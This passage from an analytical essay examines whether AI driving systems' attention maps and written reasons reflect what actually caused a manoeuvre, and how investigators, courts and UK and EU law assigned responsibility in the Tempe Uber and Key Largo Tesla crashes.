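| Junction, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

PlanT's attention mostly highlighted the vehicle directly ahead. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this comes from its training, in which it imitated a program that sets its speed according to the vehicle in front. At one junction, attention highlighted a vehicle ahead that was leaving, but not one crossing the car's path.

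These figures probably make attention look somewhat worse than it is. An object that slowed the car by 1.5 m/s counted as irrelevant, although many passengers would notice the difference. The researchers also removed only one object at a time, so if two approaching cars each blocked a turn, removing either would have changed nothing, and highlighting either would have counted as an error. Still, an investigator with only an attention map would have little reason to trust it at a busy junction.

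### Hiding the danger

Another test is to hide the real danger and check whether this changes the model's decision more than hiding something harmless does. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, showed videos of accidents to small vision-language models, which had to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping their speed. In the moments before each collision, the researchers masked the object that caused it, an irrelevant object or a patch of background.

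People who did the task changed their decisions mostly when the researchers masked the cause, but the models changed theirs about as often when the researchers masked an irrelevant object. Across all 16 versions of the models, the two rates were within 6.5 percentage points of each other. One version of Qwen2.5-VL changed its decision in 45.7% of cases when the researchers masked the cause, 45.7% when they masked an irrelevant object and 45.8% when they masked background. That version may be unstable, or the masks themselves may affect its decisions, but in either case its decisions weren't specifically tied to the cause.

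Oh and Lee had trained half of these versions to write a counterfactual explanation of what would have prevented the accident, and only then decide. In ordinary videos without an accident, Qwen2.5-VL chose to slow down or stop 69% of the time with this training and 25% without it. But it was no better at responding to the actual danger. So training a model to write reasons can affect its driving without making the reasons true.

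These were general-purpose models of one to seven billion parameters, adapted to choose among three options. The result may not hold for larger models built for driving.

### Written reasons and the "chain of causation"

NVIDIA tried to tie written reasons more closely to driving by training Alpamayo on a "chain of causation", a reason that links a particular decision to evidence in the scene. Xiaomi EV's *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes a similar way to produce these reasons. Software finds the moments in a recorded drive when the driver changed speed or direction. Rules pick out likely factors, such as a traffic signal or a vehicle close ahead. A vision-language model then refines the list and writes an explanation, which people correct. The explanation is still an inference about why a human driver acted, and a model can learn to reproduce it even though its own driving may not depend on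 that reason.

There is some evidence that the training helps. Oh and Lee cite NVIDIA's paper among those that report better driving with this kind of reasoning. Xiaomi asked people to judge written reasons for 298 difficult scenes without telling them which model had produced each one. A reason passed only if it identified the right factors and decisions, connected them correctly and invented nothing. The pass rates were 84.2% for Xiaomi's own model, 78.5% for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super and 68.1% for Qwen-Drive. But the judges compared each reason with the scene, so a reason could pass without being what caused the manoeuvre. In the example at the start of this section, "Stopped for the red light" would pass even if the network had responded only to the broken-down vehicle.

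Causal labels may also help a model learn even if it doesn't write out its reasoning while driving. Training Xiaomi's smallest model on several tasks together, including identifying causes, cut its error in predicting paths over five seconds by about 54%, with no extra computation during planning. The other tasks included perception, so causal labels may account for only part of the improvement. When Qwen-Drive wrote out its reasoning before planning, its error fell only from 1.82 to 1.80 metres.

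*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against relying on written reasons. It uses 850 nuScenes scenes and sorts the visible objects into three groups. An active object affects the car now, a dormant one could soon do so, and a distractor does neither. At a green light, the light is active, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, and a car parked out of the way is a distractor. An AI model drafted the labels, and human reviewers corrected them in 46% of the scenes. The benchmark includes 7,285 questions based on these scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red, and 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes.

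Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. The best, a general-purpose model called Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, where guessing would score 45.8%. Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA built on Cosmos-Reason-2, scored only 36.9%, perhaps partly because the test marked any answer it couldn't parse as wrong. Chembu and colleagues also compared four driving models with general models that share their base, and all four driving models scored lower, by 2 to 34 points. They attribute the gap to rewards that tie the reasoning to familiar paths, but four pairs are too few to establish that.

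Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no relation to accuracy in predicting the car's path (a correlation of −0.1), though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. Alpamayo, for example, answered the questions poorly, but when a prompt described a change to the scene, its path was on average 2.7 metres from the reference, the second-best result of the 13.

Chembu and colleagues also replaced the models' written reasoning with reasons for contradictory manoeuvres. Alpamayo 1.5 planned the same path whichever reason it received. Another driving model, OpenREAD, did the same whenever it had visual input. This is the right experiment to test whether the written reason affects the planned path, but they ran it on only one scene. For now, chain-of-causation training seems to produce plausible reasons and may improve driving, but there is no good evidence that Alpamayo's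 written reason determines its path.

### What an investigator needs

| Method | What it can establish about one manoeuvre | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with one thing changed | Whether that thing was a but-for cause | The recorded inputs, the same software and a way to alter the scene |
| Rerun with combinations changed | Overlapping causes, among the candidates tested | The same, and often hundreds of runs |
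| Planner's log | Which constraint or cost decided the choice | A modular planner that records its alternatives |
| Object removal from images | Whether an object affected the planned path | The model, realistic editing and repeated runs |
| Attention map | Where to look first | The network's internal weights |
| Written reason | What the model wrote, but not what moved the car | The text, plus the model if someone is to test it with other reasons |

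A rerun counts as evidence about one manoeuvre only if the company has kept the exact software version, the map, the sensor data and any messages from remote staff. The messages can be decisive. For example, Waymo could rerun the Austin school-bus incident with the remote agent's answer changed from "No" to "Yes" and see whether the car would have stayed where it was. The driving data recorder described in UN recommendations would not store enough data for such a rerun.

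If the software samples its paths at random, the company also needs to have saved the random numbers. Suppose a car stops in all of 100 reruns with a pedestrian present and in 60 of 100 without one. The pedestrian made a stop more likely, but this particular stop might have happened anyway. Rerunning the software with the original random numbers and the pedestrian removed would show whether that one plan would still have included a stop.

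Later plans are harder to reconstruct because removing the pedestrian would also have changed what other drivers did. A simulator can only estimate their reactions, so the conclusion becomes less certain with each second after the change.

Outsiders usually have none of this. They may learn what generally makes the cars stop by filming many approaches, but to find out why one car stopped on one occasion, they would normally need the company to run the test or hand over what the test requires.

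## How investigators, courts and the public assign responsibility

Even with complete records, investigators may find several causes for one crash. Suppose the software misjudged a pedestrian, the person supervising it wasn't looking, and the company had halved the number of supervisors. Changing any one of these might have prevented the pedestrian's death. Which cause gets the most attention depends partly on who is examining the crash and why. An investigating agency wants to prevent future crashes, a criminal court decides whether somebody deserves punishment, and a civil court decides who pays.

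### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software interpreted Herzberg as the SUV approached at about 44 mph.

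| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
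| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators had occasionally encountered people doing this.

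The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. The software didn't alert the operator when the wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

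Removing only the one-second wait might have changed little. By a rough calculation, the SUV was 22 metres away when the wait began and needed to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. Uber had limited both the software's braking, to 7 m/s², and how quickly that braking could build up. Within those limits, braking at once would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Tempe police found that the SUV could average about 9 m/s² on that road, so immediate full braking might have stopped it in time or left only a slow impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Based on Volvo's simulations, this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

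The operator was streaming a video on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. This is probably an underestimate. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the SUV's stopping time from the time it would have taken to reach Herzberg at full speed, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance.

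### Why the operator came first

The board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and failing to deal with their complacency. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

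The but-for test doesn't produce this order. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but so might the second operator Uber had removed from its vehicles, or software that kept a record of where Herzberg had been. One reason to put the operator first is that the operator's failure was closest to the crash. The NTSB called it the "immediate cause" in an announcement carried in ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber*. Another reason is presumably that the board expected experimental software to make mistakes, and Uber had employed the operator to catch them.

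The NTSB's evidence makes a good case for holding Uber primarily responsible. The operator had driven the same route 73 times without a crash, and the board considered long distraction a typical effect of trusting automation too much. Earlier on the trip that ended in the collision, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Uber's cameras recorded this sort of behaviour, but the company rarely checked the recordings. The board's chairman at the time, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of Uber's decisions, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). In IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), he described the actions of both the software and the operator as "symptoms of a deeper problem".

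The board has treated human error differently in other cases. Jennifer Homendy, who signed the Tempe report as a member and now chairs the NTSB, argued that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence" (Homendy (2026), in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*). One of her examples was SpaceShipTwo, a spacecraft that broke up during a 2014 test flight. The board found that the probable cause was the builder's failure to protect against a single human error. By the same reasoning, the probable cause in Tempe would be Uber's failure to protect against a single distracted operator.

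That would have been a more useful finding for preventing crashes, because a company can redesign a job but can't stop people from getting bored. The board's recommendations do reflect this, since all six were addressed to regulators, the state of Arizona, an association of vehicle administrators and Uber, not to operators.

The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. But readers can easily mistake its finding of "probable cause" for a verdict. For example, NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the board found the operator's inattention to be the "main cause".

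Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020 and declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she was looking at work messages on another phone. They also argued that Uber shared the blame, and that a crash was bound to happen eventually once it put operators in the vehicles alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Both arguments can be right. The court had to decide what she deserved for her own conduct, so it could reduce her sentence because of Uber's failings but couldn't make Uber a defendant.

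### The Key Largo verdict

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a company. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. As in the later crash near Houston, the driver's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed.

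Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla and asked for the "collision snapshot", the data the car had saved about the crash. Tesla said it couldn't find it. The plaintiffs' lawyers hired a hacker, who found the data within minutes on a copy of the car's computer, along with evidence that Tesla had received it moments after the crash (FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025)). Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy", according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. The judge rejected the claim that Tesla had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith.

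The snapshot showed what the cameras had detected, including Benavides Leon, according to The Spokesman-Review. IBTimes UK's *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash* reports that the car identified the hazard seconds before impact but did not brake. This evidence is damaging to Tesla, but it doesn't establish that the software malfunctioned, because Tesla had designed its emergency braking only for vehicles ahead in the same lane.

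The plaintiffs argued that this design was itself a defect. They said Autopilot had two other defects: it worked on roads it wasn't meant for, and it checked for hands on the wheel instead of eyes on the road. They also argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had not warned drivers adequately.

Tesla (2025) argued the opposite in a motion to overturn the verdict. McGee was speeding, with his hands on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator. He had ignored five alerts in the last 75 seconds and had never read the manual. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road. Tesla had also tested the best cars of 2019 and found that none could have avoided the crash. It concluded that McGee was the "sole but-for and proximate cause".

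McGee's admission establishes that the crash wouldn't have happened without his inattention, but the same may be true of Tesla's design, so the admission doesn't support the word "sole". Tesla's better argument is that nobody knows what McGee would have done in a different car. He told police that he had been using cruise control when he looked down, which suggests that he was relying on the car. But people also reach for dropped phones in cars with no driver assistance. Tesla's tests are good evidence that better emergency braking wasn't achievable in 2019, but they are less relevant to whether Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on that road.

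In August 2025 the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It is unclear from the verdict which of the alleged defects persuaded the jurors.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the verdict as a warning that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may not work with juries. The strategy had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. The plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla, according to the law school's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The victims in Key Largo were bystanders, which may have made jurors less willing to clear Tesla on the basis of the driver's fault.

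The award against Tesla includes $42.57 million in compensation for its 33% share of the fault, which implies total compensation of $129 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The other $200 million is punitive damages, which don't depend on Tesla's share of the fault. The two amounts add up to the $243 million reported in headlines.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supported" it, according to The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a CarComplaints account hostile to the ruling, reports that she treated the manual's statements about Autopilot more as instructions than as warnings.

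Tesla has appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla again argued that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in early December.

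### Who pays in Britain

The Key Largo plaintiffs waited more than six years for a verdict. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is meant to spare victims such a wait. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it injures, including the person in the driver's seat. They don't have to prove that anyone was negligent. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, which leaves any dispute about the software to companies that can afford experts.

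The insurer can, however, refuse to pay an insured person who made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. It also owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if their negligence in letting it drive itself was the only cause of the accident.

Victims must still show that the vehicle caused the accident. A partial cause is enough under the Act, which doesn't define "cause". Suppose a self-driving car correctly brakes for a child and a van runs into the back of it. The collision wouldn't have happened if the car hadn't braked, so the braking is a but-for cause. A court would probably require more than that before making the car's insurer pay the van driver.

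The insurer has a duty to pay, but under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 the authorised self-driving entity must make sure the car drives properly. Regulators can fine this company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. Withholding safety information from regulators, or giving them false safety information, can be a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents to reduce future risks but, like the NTSB, will not assign blame.

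The law is much less clear for a supervised robotaxi, which has a safety driver on board. Under the 2018 Act, a vehicle is driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. A robotaxi that needs a safety driver therefore seems to fall outside the insurer's special duty, even if its software makes every decision. The safety driver also isn't a user-in-charge, so they lack that role's immunity from prosecution.

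A pedestrian injured by a supervised robotaxi would therefore have to prove under ordinary law that somebody was negligent or that the vehicle was defective. English courts hold even learner drivers to the standard of a competent driver, and might do the same to safety drivers. But a competent driver who is steering may notice a danger sooner than a competent person who has been watching software steer for three hours, and it is unclear which of them a court would use as the standard. If the safety driver was negligent, their employer would normally have to pay the damages, but the driver could still face prosecution alone, as in Tempe. It seems wrong that a victim should find it harder to claim when the vehicle is still being tested than when the government has authorised it.

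### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's new product liability directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so cars already on the road by then stay under the 1985 directive. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Unlike the British insurance rule, it applies to driver assistance as well as to self-driving cars.

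An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This would often be impossible with a learned policy, so courts must presume part of the case in certain situations:

- **Defect:** the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction causes the harm in ordinary use.
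- **Causation:** the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
- **Either or both:** technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. If an automated car hits a clearly visible pedestrian on a dry road, a court might well regard that as an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. The manufacturer could respond with sensor records showing, for example, that the pedestrian stepped out too late for any car to stop. A company that keeps good records therefore has a better chance of defending itself, and one that refuses to disclose them risks losing because of that refusal.

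A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from an update under its control. This matters for cars like Waymo's, because a new software release changed how they behaved around school buses.

The directive would also have divided the Key Largo damages differently. If a defect and a third party's conduct together cause harm, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and can then try to recover part of it from the third party. On the jury's figures, Tesla would have owed $129 million in compensation instead of $42.57 million, and would have had to pursue McGee for his 67%. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, so Tesla would have owed less in total.

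### Whom people blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues tested whom people blame for a crash. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control of it. The primary driver drove, and the secondary driver could intervene. Either could be a person or a machine.

In some cases, only one driver made a mistake, for example when the car was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly intervened. Participants mostly blamed whoever had made the mistake, whether human or machine. In other cases, both drivers made mistakes, because the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene. When one of these two drivers was a machine, participants blamed the machine less.

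Tempe and Key Largo both resemble the case in which the driver and the car each make a mistake. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would be too lenient towards faulty automation in such cases, and they suggested that national safety rules might work better than leaving standards to juries. The Key Largo jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, but it was not lenient towards Tesla, which it ordered to pay $200 million in punitive damages. A single verdict can't test the theory, especially as those jurors heard far more evidence than any participant in an experiment.

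Other experiments have found a bias against machines. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), Liu and Du ran four experiments with about 1,000 participants. They described equivalent crashes in partly automated cars, some caused by the person and some by the automation. Participants judged the crashes caused by automation more harshly, blamed the automation and its creators more, and thought the victims should receive more compensation, partly because these crashes provoked stronger negative feelings.

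This doesn't fit neatly with the finding that people blame whoever makes the mistake, human or machine. But both results would make sense if people blame a machine more when it fails alone than when a careless human is also at fault.

People may blame an automated vehicle for a crash that another driver caused. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in three experiments, reported in *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (2025). When the vehicle that was not at fault was automated, participants considered its maker more liable than either a human driver in the same position or the maker of a human-driven car. The automated vehicle attracted their attention, so they were more likely to imagine how it could have avoided the crash.

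Asking what would have happened if the vehicle had acted differently is a legitimate way to look for causes, but the bias comes from asking it about only one of the vehicles. If a motorcyclist runs into the back of a robotaxi, people may wonder whether the robotaxi could have moved out of the way, but not ask the same about an ordinary car. This could make crashes expensive for robotaxi companies even when their vehicles drive well. However, the participants judged short written stories and had no money at stake, so the size of the effect in court is unknown.

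### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

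Tempe seems an obvious example, since the only person convicted was an hourly employee who had designed neither the system nor its testing. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, on the Arizona State Law Journal's site, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. If the operator's only chance to react had been the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, the answer would clearly be no.

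The operator in the Tempe crash was supposed to watch the road, not wait for an alert, and she would have had at least two seconds to react if she had been watching. She could steer and brake at any time, so she had a good deal of control over the collision, and some of the blame was fair. But she didn't control the decisions to have one operator do a monotonous job that people predictably do badly, to use software that didn't account for jaywalkers, and to rarely check whether she was paying attention. Elish's claim is right about Tempe in the narrower sense that prosecuting only the operator left those decisions without any criminal consequence.

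The claim that blame falls on the nearest person is weaker as a general prediction. Elish's examples show how this can happen, but not how often it does. The Key Largo jury blamed both the driver and the manufacturer, and California took away Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The experiments are also mixed. Awad and colleagues' results support the claim when both the human and the machine make mistakes, but the results on crashes caused by other drivers suggest that people sometimes blame the company too readily.

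A legislature can also keep the nearest human from automatically absorbing the blame, as Britain has done with the user-in-charge's immunity.

### Whether learned systems leave a responsibility gap

Elish worries that the wrong person will get the blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias worries instead that nobody can fairly be blamed. He argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee its behaviour. The makers of a machine that keeps learning can't fully do either, because its behaviour depends partly on what it has learned. The machine itself can't take the blame because it isn't a moral agent. He concludes that some of its actions leave a gap where responsibility would normally be.

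The Tempe crash is weaker support for the argument than it might seem. Nobody at Uber could have predicted that the software would classify Herzberg as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. But people at Uber had decided that the software should discard an object's history each time it reclassified the object, ignore the possibility of jaywalking and wait before braking. They could have foreseen that these choices were dangerous.

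This is also the best general reply to Matthias, because responsibility doesn't require a person to predict the exact failure. A dog owner who lets an aggressive dog run loose in a park is responsible if it bites someone, even if the owner couldn't have known whom it would bite. Likewise, a company that puts a learned policy on the road knows the policy will sometimes make mistakes, and can test it, limit where it drives and add safeguards. The NTSB reasoned similarly when it criticised Uber for not managing failures that any developer should expect.

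In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm accepts that an automated car can be a kind of agent, but one that acts in collaboration with people who supervise it and can change how it works. These people are more like managers than bystanders, so they remain responsible even for manoeuvres they didn't choose. This argument works well for a company that monitors its fleet and updates the software, but less well for an owner who can only switch the system off.

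Neither reply closes the gap completely. Suppose a developer has tested its system thoroughly and operated it cautiously for years, and the car then drives past a stopped school bus for a reason nobody could have found in advance. A human driver who did that would usually be at fault, but in this case nobody has been careless. Insurance and strict product liability can still compensate a victim, because neither depends on fault.

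When an automated driving system causes a fatal crash, the victim's family has nobody to blame. John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap" in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) and warns that people who want someone to punish may choose a scapegoat. If nobody was in the driver's seat, the scapegoat could be a remote assistant who had a few seconds to answer a badly worded question.
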